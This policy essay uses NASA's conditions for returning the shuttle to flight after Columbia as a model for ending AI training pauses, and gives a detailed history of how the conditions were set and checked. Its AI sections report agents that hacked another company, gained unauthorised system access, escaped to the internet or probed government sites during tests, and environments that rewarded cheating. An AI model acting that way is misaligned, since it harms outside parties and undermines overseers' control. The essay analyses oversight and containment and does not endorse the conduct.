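# NASA's return-to-flight conditions after Columbia as a model for ending an AI pause

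## The Columbia grounding and the AI pauses of 2026

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning from orbit, killing all seven people aboard. NASA grounded its three remaining shuttles for almost two and a half years, until the next launch in July 2005. It ended the grounding through a formal procedure in which an investigating board listed what NASA had to do before flying again, a separate group examined whether NASA had done it, and the head of the agency decided whether to launch.

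AI developers now face a similar problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work over safety concerns and then had to decide when to resume. Some researchers want a much longer pause covering every major developer, which someone would eventually have to end. NASA's procedure is an example of how to end a pause, including what happens when some conditions prove too hard to meet.

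### The accident and its causes

A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of an orbiter, a huge External Tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The orbiter was the winged craft that carried the crew and glided back to a runway. It was attached to the side of the tank, which held very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's engines. The boosters were also attached to the tank, one on each side. Insulating foam covered the tank to keep the propellants cold and limit ice on the outside.

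The orbiter re-entered the atmosphere so fast that the heat would have melted its aluminium frame, so NASA covered it in a thermal protection system. Tiles shielded most of the underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite material, shielded the nose and the front edges of the wings, where the heat was worst. Engineers had designed the system to withstand heat, but not to be repaired in space.

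According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, a piece of foam came off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing near the eighth carbon panel on its leading edge. The foam came from a ramp over one of the fittings that joined the orbiter to the tank. It broke a hole in the leading edge, and the crew then spent about sixteen days in orbit. During re-entry, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure from within, weakening the wing until the orbiter went out of control and broke apart. The board concluded that, given the orbiter's design, nobody could have survived the break-up.

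The investigation took nearly seven months. The board had 13 members and a staff of more than 120, supported by some 400 NASA engineers, and they reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Early on, the members came to doubt that the accident was a random event, and they widened the inquiry to include NASA's history, budgets and politics. Their report gives the organisational causes as much weight as the foam. NASA had accepted compromises in the shuttle's design to get the programme approved. It then ran the fleet for years with too little money, shifting priorities and schedule pressure, and treated a vehicle still in development as a routine one. Engineers and managers relied on past success when they should have tested. Safety information and professional disagreements failed to pass between departments, and people made decisions through an informal chain of command outside the agency's rules.

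The summary by the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which later assessed NASA's repairs, gives several examples. NASA had been citing the planned completion of a space station module in February 2004 as evidence that it could keep to a schedule. While Columbia was in orbit, the agency passed up the chance to ask other federal agencies for help in assessing the orbiter's condition. Before the accident, it also knew surprisingly little about how strong an impact the carbon panels could withstand.

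Engineers can test a redesigned foam ramp, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether an agency has stopped putting schedules ahead of safety. That difference affected what anyone could reasonably demand of NASA before the next launch.

### Who set the conditions, who checked them and who launched

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published the first volume of its report in August 2003 with 29 recommendations. It wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next launch, and these became the return-to-flight conditions. The board said it strongly supported flying again at the earliest date consistent with safety, so it wrote the list as a way to end the grounding.

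The Stafford-Covey Return to Flight Task Group, led by former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, assessed NASA's work on the conditions. The group was external to NASA, though NASA's Administrator had chartered it and appointed its leaders. Its remit was limited to comparing, condition by condition, what NASA had done with what the accident board had intended. The group wrote that it "can not, and will not" judge whether the next flight was safe, and that only NASA could define and accept the remaining risk.

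The launch decision stayed with the NASA Administrator and his staff, and neither outside body had a veto. The Task Group found that NASA had met all but three of the 15 conditions, and NASA launched the shuttle Discovery the following month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2003 | Columbia breaks apart on its return |
| 13 June 2003 | The NASA Administrator appoints two veteran astronauts to lead the Task Group |
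| August 2003 | The accident board publishes its report |
| 27 June 2005 | The Task Group holds its last public meeting |
| 28 June 2005 | The Task Group releases its executive summary |
| July 2005 | Discovery launches |
| 17 August 2005 | The Task Group delivers its full final report |

The archived website of the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) shows a slightly odd sequence of events. NASA chose the people who would lead the group's checks about two months before the accident board published its full list of conditions. The public could read the group's verdicts before the launch, but the full report came out only after Discovery had flown.

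### What counts as an AI pause

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to training or developing the most capable AI models. A company can pause on its own, or many developers can pause together under an agreement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes much the same distinction, using the milder word "pacing". Within a company, pacing means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Across the field, it means arrangements that keep competitors from lowering one another's standards, and Anthropic wants those arrangements to be verifiable.

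The difference between a unilateral pause and an agreed one matters most at the end. A company that stopped on its own can restart whenever its managers choose, and it loses ground to rivals each week it waits. Under an agreement, each developer would need to know that the others had stopped, and all of them would need a common basis for deciding when the halt was over. By early December 2026 only individual companies had paused, but pressure for wider action was growing. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. OpenAI has since said that it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development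 should "slow or stop".

Even people who want slower AI development disagree about a general halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can make the technology safe. He wants to slow down "enough to navigate it safely". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) proposes stopping AI research and development to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume without a deal only if the talks failed and China seemed determined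 to race ahead.

Much of the dispute is about how long the safety work will take. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, the conditions for ending a long pause would have to include research results that nobody has yet. The halts of 2026 were more modest, and the companies could spend most of the time on engineering.

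### The halts of 2026

Developers train a large model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, but the latest one affects pretraining.

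The first pause followed an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The hack caught OpenAI's officials unaware, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 18 August the company announced that it had slowed model training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a then upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities.

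OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Staff used the time to harden the company's research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend the monitoring. The company stopped and restarted work in stages, and this pause was only one part of that. Right after the July incident, it had also barred its most advanced models from any run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to see which could safely resume. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra.

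Anthropic disclosed its pause at the end of August. On 30 July the company had reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own testing. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had previously argued there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The company now said it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its in-house tests. For several weeks it had also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises its tasks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning was running again, but some environments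 remained closed until a person could review them, and others until the automatic monitor was improved.

News reports made this sound broader than it was. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models, but Anthropic's own account covers only the riskier environments. The same account describes an earlier stop, in April, that had little to do with any public incident. Anthropic had been producing practice environments faster than it could vet them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. It froze all changes to them for about a month, found problems in more than a tenth, and put those back into use only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. These were restart conditions of a sort, though Anthropic both wrote them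 and judged whether its staff had met them.

OpenAI's second pause was shorter and broader than its first. It ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A research model had triggered the pause by gaining unauthorised access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story of 27 September, dated the decision to Friday 25 September, five days after the start date in OpenAI's later account. The decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to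 pause again as AI advanced.

While that halt was still on, OpenAI published early guidelines. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, they would produce a full safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead.

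Anthropic's delay of its next model is different again, because no accident came before it. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports Amodei's 30 November announcement that the company had moved pretraining from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei described the move as proactive, prompted by neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one. He also said that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

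On the same day, Anthropic announced a second measure that is easy to confuse with the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A release pause keeps a finished model from the public but does not by itself stop the company from training the next one or using it internally, so it falls outside the definition of an AI pause.

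OpenAI would restart when "we are confident", and Anthropic will wait if "we are not satisfied", so each company judges its own progress. Both turned to outsiders, including the evaluation group METR, to review the summer's incidents, but neither company's August post gives an outside body any say over when training resumes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down. After Columbia, separate bodies shared the work of returning to flight, though NASA, which wanted to fly, made the final decision. Nobody has yet settled who should set the conditions for ending an AI pause, who should check that they have been met, and who should decide whether to resume.

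## Setting the conditions for a restart

Of the 15 return-to-flight conditions, some required new hardware, some required a change of procedure, and one required only a plan. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) groups all its recommendations by subject, in no order of priority, and marks these 15 as conditions for return to flight. Each recommendation's number refers to a section of the report, so R3.2-1 comes from section 3.2.

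| Purpose | Condition | What the accident board wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | R3.2-1 | A programme to stop the tank shedding debris |
| Withstand it | R3.3-2 | A programme to toughen the orbiter against minor debris damage and find out how much it could take |
| See it | R3.4-1 | At least three useful camera views from liftoff until the boosters separate |
| | R3.4-2 | Sharp images of the tank after it separates, sent to the ground |
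| | R3.4-3 | Sharp images of the underside of the wings |
| Inspect and repair | R3.3-1 | A plan for inspecting every carbon component |
| | R6.4-1 | A way to inspect and repair the thermal protection system in orbit |
| Fix parts and procedures | R4.2-1 | Tested and qualified bolt catchers |
| | R4.2-3 | At least two employees present whenever workers seal an area before flight |
| | R4.2-5 | A return to the industry's definition of "foreign object debris" |
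| | R10.3-1 | Photographs of critical systems that differ from their engineering drawings |
| Improve management | R6.2-1 | A flight schedule that matches the available resources |
| | R6.3-1 | Emergency training for the team that manages missions |
| | R6.3-2 | An agreement with a federal imagery agency to photograph every shuttle in orbit |
| | R9.1-1 | A detailed plan for reorganising engineering and safety oversight |

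The conditions on debris were layered. NASA was to stop debris at its source, make the orbiter better able to survive a strike, and find and repair any damage before re-entry. Several other conditions had no direct connection with the accident. The two-person rule, for example, came from the board's search for sabotage, which found no evidence of it. The definition of foreign object debris mattered because Kennedy Space Center had begun to call anything workers found during routine preparation "processing debris", which kept it out of the count of foreign objects.

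The other 14 recommendations covered what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called "continuing to fly". Some dealt with the shuttle's ageing, such as better wiring inspections and a full recertification if NASA wanted to fly it beyond 2010. The most ambitious would have created an engineering authority independent of schedules and budgets and given the safety office direct control over safety staff. The board thought NASA could not reasonably be expected to finish these changes before the next launch. It also expected people to become less careful as their memory of the accident faded. To hold NASA to the slower reforms, R9.1-1 called for a plan before launch and then yearly reports to Congress. The board admitted that it could not say who would follow up on the reforms, and it left enforcement to Congress and the White House.

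### How the wording affected the checks

R4.2-1 was one of the easiest conditions to check, because anyone with the test results could compare them with a standard NASA already had. The accident board told NASA to "test and qualify" the bolt catchers but gave no number. When the heavy bolt joining the top of each booster to the tank splits to release the booster, a catcher traps part of it. NASA's existing specification required a safety factor of 1.4, meaning that the catcher had to withstand 1.4 times the expected load. The Return to Flight Task Group reported that tests prompted by the board's questions had given a factor of 0.956 for the catchers flown on Columbia. NASA designed a new catcher and qualified that instead.

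R3.2-1 was much harder to interpret. It required NASA to "initiate an aggressive program to eliminate all" debris shedding from the tank's insulation. On a literal reading, NASA could have met the condition on the day the programme started. If the programme also had to succeed, the word "all" set a standard that no version of this tank could reach, as the Task Group acknowledged. The Task Group was judging what the board had intended, so it chose a standard between the two and assessed whether the tank still shed critical debris. That was sensible, but the working standard then came from the group checking the condition rather than from the condition's text.

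R9.1-1 was weak because NASA could meet it by writing a good plan, even if the reorganisation later failed. R6.2-1 dealt with schedule pressure, and the Task Group noted the board's concern that nobody can define or measure when such pressure becomes harmful. R6.4-1 called for repairs to "the widest possible range" of damage, which gave engineers no obvious way to tell when they had done enough.

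### Accepting the conditions

Seven members of the Task Group thought NASA had accepted the list too quickly. In an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, they argued that NASA promised to carry out every condition before its engineers had studied what that would involve (Crippen, Daniel et al., 2005). They wrote their observations before Discovery launched and acknowledged that these went beyond the group's charter.

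NASA had a list of the shuttle's known hardware risks and a programme of upgrades. The seven members thought it should have ranked the board's conditions against those risks and spent its money where it would reduce total risk most. The board had acknowledged that it had not weighed its recommendations against the needs of the whole shuttle programme. A proper study might have favoured a tougher orbiter or a redesigned tank over repeated attempts to fix the foam. It would also have given NASA a realistic idea of how long the grounding needed to last. Once NASA had made its promise publicly, backing away would have looked like failure, so managers began to accept "best effort" instead of the original standard. The members warned that turning requirements into goals when they became difficult signalled to staff that "nothing is mandatory".

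A precise requirement can still be wrong. Early computer models suggested that the orbiter's carbon panels could survive impacts of up to 1,500 foot-pounds, or about 2,000 joules. NASA made that figure a limit for the engineers modifying the tank, although nobody had validated the models. Tests on real panels later showed that they could not reliably withstand such impacts, but the engineers had already modified tanks to meet the limit.

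There is also a strong case for accepting every condition, which the seven members conceded was "perhaps even necessary under the circumstances". NASA had lost a crew after years of deciding for itself that falling foam was tolerable. If it had then chosen which of the investigators' conditions to follow, few people would have had reason to trust its choice. A company that pauses after its own safety failure has the same problem. One solution is for the outside body that writes the conditions to study whether they are feasible before publishing them. It could also reconsider the conditions when circumstances change. The seven members thought NASA missed an opportunity for this when the President decided to retire the shuttle by 2010.

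NASA had cancelled an earlier project on in-orbit repair in 1980, when it seemed unlikely to produce useful results before the first shuttle flight. After Columbia, the accident board made repair a condition of flying again. In response, Crippen and colleagues' other main argument was that nobody can reliably schedule research, which is perhaps a reason to leave it off such a list. They made one exception, for a capability so important that NASA could not risk lives without it. That exception matters a great deal for a long AI pause, because the people who propose such a pause generally believe that the missing research is what would make development survivable.

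### Ending a halt on a date or on evidence

NASA also had a launch date throughout the grounding. The seven members published a table showing that the agency changed the date 14 times. The selection below leaves out small changes in spring 2005 and the final delays in July.

| Date of meeting | Planned launch | Days away |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2003 | 3 April 2003 | 51 |
| 25 February 2003 | 21 July 2003 | 146 |
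| 17 April 2003 | 1 October 2003 | 167 |
| 22 May 2003 | 18 December 2003 | 210 |
| 29 July 2003 | 11 March 2004 | 226 |
| 6 October 2003 | 12 September 2004 | 342 |
| 9 March 2004 | 6 March 2005 | 362 |
| 29 October 2004 | 12 May 2005 | 195 |
| 29 April 2005 | 13 July 2005 | 75 |

NASA had set five new launch dates before the accident board published its conditions. Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, but for most of the grounding, engineers believed they had less than a year, and often only a few months, so they chose solutions that fit that schedule. On the first tank, NASA used a simple drip lip to control ice on a liquid oxygen line, despite evidence that the line might need a heater. It later had to bring the shuttle back from the launch pad to install a heater. NASA also chose the sensors for inspecting the orbiter in orbit before it knew the smallest damage they had to detect. Staff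 repeatedly told the Task Group that they would have chosen differently if they had known the grounding would last two years.

An end date is attractive for an AI pause because everyone can see when it arrives. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rates ways of relaxing a limit on the computing power used to train AI. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability but low on accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the danger. Developers who expect a limit to expire can also spend the time preparing to expand as soon as it does. Anthropic has delayed its next model with a target of January and promised to wait longer if the safety work is unfinished. NASA's dates were also movable, but they still affected the engineering.

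Finke examined international agreements on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They mainly describe how a dissatisfied country can leave, so they are little help in deciding what evidence should end an AI pause. Finke recommends starting with a five-year limit on AI training, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the member states could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. NASA also stopped first, grounding the shuttle almost seven months before it received the accident board's list of conditions. But the grounding had no expiry date that would have let NASA resume flights if the board had failed to agree.

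### Restart conditions for AI

The shortest published list of conditions is in the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people at essentially all intellectual work, until the work has "strong public buy-in" and there is a "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. It does not define "broad" or "strong", or name anyone to judge whether the conditions have been met.

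A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

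- a strong research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds "with due caution"

Scher and colleagues say that the details are still open to debate, and that world leaders might add conditions on issues such as unemployment or concentrated power.

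The draft is far more exact about what the halt forbids. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If a permitted run shows worrying behaviour, a technical body can pause it until that body considers it safe to continue, but the draft gives no test for that decision. Ending the whole halt would be harder. Under the terms in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the members would review the agreement every three years, and fundamental changes would need consensus on an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Either government could therefore keep the restrictions in place.

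The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a detailed scenario the group recommends, in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the proposal as an arms control deal that slows the AI race while research on aligning and controlling AI continues. The announcement gives the year but no test that developers must pass first. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the length of the slowdown, so 2040 should not be read as an expiry date.

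OpenAI's conditions in autumn 2026 were much narrower. The research model behind its September pause had reached the internet through the service that looks up network addresses. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that before starting a fresh training run, OpenAI said it would verify that it had closed this gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers try to get around the safeguards. It said it was testing two independent layers of blocking and new alerts for suspicious traffic. Its plans for shutdown were vaguer. The run should have stopped automatically but continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI said only that it was "addressing these operational gaps". Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training after tightening security and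 barring internet access.

The table puts these conditions in rough order, starting with the easiest to check.

| Restart condition | Source | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The known route to the internet is closed | OpenAI | Try to get through it |
| Alerts detect suspicious traffic | OpenAI | Stage a breach and see whether the alert works |
| A globally monitored AI project exists | Scher and colleagues | Confirm that it exists, then judge whether it is cautious |
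| Strong controls on misuse and spread | Scher and colleagues | Test the controls and examine incident records |
| Strong public buy-in | Statement on Superintelligence | Hold polls or votes, after agreeing on a threshold |
| A record of solving alignment problems | Scher and colleagues | Review the research, after agreeing which problems count |
| Scientific consensus on safety | Statement on Superintelligence; Scher and colleagues | Survey experts, after agreeing on the question and the majority |

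The easiest conditions to check are also the least ambitious. Closing one network route is much weaker evidence that the next generation of models will be safe than a well-founded scientific consensus would be. Finke expects this trade-off in general, and thinks experts surveyed today would give many contradictory answers. One way to narrow the question would be to have a panel of experts decide when researchers had solved a given list of specific technical problems. Someone would still have to choose problems whose solutions made AI safer, and companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording whether or not the danger had fallen.

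### Whether AI has anything to test

One objection to the comparison is that the Columbia accident had a known physical cause, which investigators could test by firing foam at a carbon panel and measuring the hole, but there is no agreed test for whether advanced AI is safe.

This difference is smaller than it looks. Investigators knew that foam had hit the wing, but they never fully established why that piece came loose. Crippen and colleagues complained that NASA had committed to a launch date before it understood the physics of foam loss. NASA admitted in its own risk document that, for one part of the tank, it had no quantitative way to show that its changes would reduce the loss. Even so, it could remove the foam ramp that had destroyed Columbia. In the same way, a developer can cut a model's access to the internet without knowing why the model tried to use it.

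Developers can test containment, monitoring and shutdown now. A restart condition could give outside testers a fixed number of weeks to find a way out of the training environment, and set time limits for raising an alarm and stopping a run. These numbers would need to be chosen carefully, as NASA's 1,500 foot-pound limit did. Finke describes a trial of defences against harmful requests in which testers spent 3,000 hours and none defeated the system on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A restart condition based only on the first trial would have been easy to verify but misleading.

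The objection is much stronger against a long pause. Supporters of a long pause want to know whether a model more capable than any existing one would stay under human control, and a containment test passed with today's models cannot settle that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's abilities, but they say nobody can confidently predict these before training. They limit computing power instead, and that limit needs regular revision because better methods have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's level.

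## Checking whether the conditions were met

On 14 April 2003, NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, wrote to Thomas Stafford, who led a standing group of advisers on the International Space Station, and asked that group to assess NASA's plans for flying again. Stafford suggested a new body, with Richard Covey running it day to day, and NASA chartered it as the Task Group on 18 July.

### An outside group on NASA's budget

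The charter placed the group under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs committees that advise federal agencies. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) describes the purpose of these committees as exchanging ideas and making recommendations to the government. The Act subjected the group to rules on conflicts of interest and open meetings but gave it no power over NASA.

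NASA also paid for the work. According to the Return to Flight Task Group's charter, reprinted in its final report, the money came from the Office of Space Flight, which oversaw the shuttle, and the estimated cost was about $2 million. NASA's Administrator appointed the members. The only member who worked for NASA, an official from its safety office, had no vote. But NASA supplied the group's executive secretary, lawyer and press officer. The group had 29 voting members at its largest and 25 by the end. One of those who left, Walter Cantrell, took a senior post in NASA's new Independent Technical Authority, whose creation the group was assessing.

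The group also depended on NASA for information. Members requested data by filling in a form, which a NASA contact could accept or reject. Most rejected requests were too broad, and the contact then worked with the member to narrow them. Members could also visit factories, watch tests and sit in on NASA's regular meetings, so they did not rely entirely on what the agency chose to send. They never independently verified NASA's published plan for returning to flight.

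The group's independence was fairly weak on paper, but the group used it. In March 2005 it cancelled a public meeting because NASA had not supplied enough documentation for the group to judge anything. In June it voted that NASA had not met the three hardest conditions.

The Return to Flight Task Group divided the conditions among three panels. Dan Crippen led the Management Panel, James Adamson the Operations Panel and Joseph Cuzzupoli the Technical Panel, according to the agenda in the group's *Public Meeting* (2004). Each panel investigated its conditions and recommended a verdict on each, and then the whole group voted. William Anders, one of the members, thought the group was too large and needed more people who had investigated accidents or managed big programmes.

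### One condition from start to finish

R3.3-1, the condition requiring NASA to produce a plan for inspecting every reinforced carbon-carbon part, went through every stage of the procedure. The Return to Flight Task Group first wrote down its interpretation, which was that NASA had to repeat the original factory inspection on all of these parts, adding newer techniques where appropriate. Members checked interpretations like this one by interviewing people who had served on the accident board.

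Members visited Kennedy Space Center in September 2003 to review the work. NASA took the carbon panels off the wings and noses of all three orbiters and sent them to the manufacturer in Dallas, where staff examined them with ultrasound, X-rays and other methods that left them intact. NASA also destroyed three panels that had flown 15, 19 and 27 missions to measure how much strength they had lost.

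On 7 April 2004 NASA submitted its closure package, the file of evidence that it had met the condition. Every package needed signatures from managers at each level, up to the leaders of human spaceflight. It had to give NASA's interpretation of the condition, describe what the agency had done and how it had verified the results, and list any open issues. Nine days later, at a public meeting, the group closed its assessment conditionally. It still wanted four things:

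- an updated maintenance document that included the panel inspections
- a resolution of every problem that inspectors had reported on Discovery and Atlantis
- a formal directive ending NASA's review of inspection techniques
- answers to the group's remaining questions about impact tests

NASA had supplied the directive and the test data by December. The other two items arrived on 2 February 2005. Meanwhile, inspectors had found damage in the nose cap of a third orbiter, Endeavour. NASA attributed it to a hidden manufacturing flaw, and the group accepted the explanation. On 17 February, at a public teleconference, the group decided that NASA had met the condition. This was ten months after the closure package arrived, even though the condition had caused little argument.

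When the group called one of the accident board's recommendations "closed", it meant only that its assessment had ended, but NASA and the press thought the recommendation was finished. The final report therefore gave each verdict as "met" or "not met". The group also warned that R3.3-1 had not made the panels stronger. NASA now knew that they matched their original specification, but that specification was written without knowledge of how much debris would hit the panels.

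### The verdicts

| Final decision | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2004 | Images of the tank (R3.4-2), bolt catchers (R4.2-1), two-person rule (R4.2-3), definition of debris (R4.2-5), imagery agreement (R6.3-2), photographs of critical systems (R10.3-1) | Met |
| 17 February 2005 | Inspection of carbon parts (R3.3-1) | Met |
| 8 June 2005 | Camera views of the launch (R3.4-1), images of the wings (R3.4-3), flight schedule (R6.2-1), emergency training (R6.3-1), reorganisation plan (R9.1-1) | Met |
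| 27 June 2005 | Debris from the tank (R3.2-1), a tougher orbiter (R3.3-2), inspection and repair in orbit (R6.4-1) | Not met |

The group had to schedule its last meeting around the launch. NASA's *Return to Flight Task Group; Meeting* (2005) gave the public less than the usual 15 days' notice and cited the launch schedule. The group received the closure packages for R3.2-1 and R3.3-2 during the meeting, and its leaders were due to see the Administrator the next morning. Members had followed both subjects for nearly two years and had attended NASA's reviews of them that month, but they had only hours to read the final packages.

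NASA failed R3.2-1 because the tank could still shed critical debris. The tank engineers had met the limits NASA gave them, but those limits turned out to be too lenient. The Technical Panel had recommended a verdict of "met", but the rest of the group outvoted it. In a minority opinion, the panel argued that NASA had started an aggressive programme to eliminate debris and had documented the remaining limitations, which is close to what the condition literally asked for.

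On R3.3-2, NASA had selected 17 ways to toughen the orbiter and finished four. It had dropped a long-term plan for stronger carbon panels after the President decided to retire the shuttle by 2010. The majority judged the condition unmet because NASA had dropped that plan and because too much work remained on ice, risk analysis and the computer models of damage. The Technical Panel dissented again, saying NASA would meet the condition once it completed the work it had listed. In 2004 the group might have handled this with a conditional closure, but NASA now planned to launch on 13 July.

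The vote on R6.4-1 was the closest. This recommendation also had a minority opinion, though the report does not attribute that one to the Technical Panel. Everyone agreed that NASA had met the inspection part. Discovery would carry five experimental repair methods, none of them certified, and no available method could have repaired a hole like Columbia's. One of the five was a plug for holes in the carbon panels up to four inches (10 centimetres) across, with cover plates that fitted 62 per cent of the wing's leading edge. Another was a filler for damaged tiles, which kept forming bubbles that NASA could not explain.

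The members agreed on these facts but disagreed about what "capability" meant. The majority thought a repair method counted only if NASA had tested it well enough to use it with confidence in an emergency. The minority thought it counted if astronauts could perform the repair in orbit and tests had shown that it could survive re-entry. They added that several accident board members had explained "the widest possible range" of damage as the widest range NASA could manage. If the group had settled on a definition of "capability" in 2003, NASA would have known what to aim for, and the members would have disagreed less two weeks before the planned launch.

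A verdict of "met" could also leave out a great deal. On 8 June the group agreed that NASA had met R6.2-1, the condition on schedule pressure, because new planning tools should prevent such pressure in future. Crippen's panel had led that assessment, yet he was also one of the seven members who described in an annex to the same report how unrealistic launch dates had distorted the engineering. The two judgements are compatible because the vote covered tools and processes rather than the managers' actions described in the annex, but anyone who read only the table of verdicts would have missed the problem.

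### A standard that moved

Crippen and colleagues, seven members of the Task Group, also described how NASA's measure of debris risk changed while the group was trying to assess it. Their account was not a finding of the whole group, but the group did agree that the tank's engineers had worked to an inadequate limit.

That limit was the 1,500 foot-pounds. NASA had modified the tanks to that figure, but the orbiter needed a lower one. Analysts tried to reconcile the two by dividing the impact the orbiter could withstand (capability) by the debris it was likely to meet (environment). At a ratio of 1.0, the orbiter could only just survive. Shuttle engineers normally wanted a margin on top of that, often a factor of 1.4.

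The result depends heavily on the inputs. If a panel can survive 900 foot-pounds and the worst expected debris strikes with 1,000, the ratio is 0.9. If the analysts instead assume more typical debris that strikes with 600 foot-pounds, the ratio rises to 1.5, even though neither the panel nor the tank has changed.

On 17 February 2005, NASA's analysts presented results that combined the worst case for the orbiter with the worst case for the debris, and almost every ratio was below 1.0. The next day, senior managers heard that the shuttle programme would look at best estimates instead wherever this happened. In March the Task Group asked whether the tank would change when the final results came in, and was told no: "we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank."

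By late April the programme had a rule for turning the new ratios into risk ratings. Critical damage was rated "remote" if the best estimate of the ratio was 1.5 or more, and "infrequent", the worse rating, if it was lower. One joint on the tank scored 1.1. Some engineers argued that they understood the joint well enough to rate the risk remote anyway. Midway through the review, the programme's managers announced that 1.5 was only a guideline.

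Managers turned to best estimates only after the worst-case inputs had given a result that ruled out flying. Using best estimates was still reasonable, because everyone agreed that the worst conditions were unlikely to occur together, and each model in the worst-case calculation already had a safety factor of 1.4. The programme later abandoned the ratio when the new Administrator, Michael Griffin, directed it to do more probabilistic analysis, which estimates the likelihood of critical damage by simulating debris strikes many times with varying inputs. That was a better method, but the seven members noted that nobody ever wrote down a full set of assumptions for some of the models.

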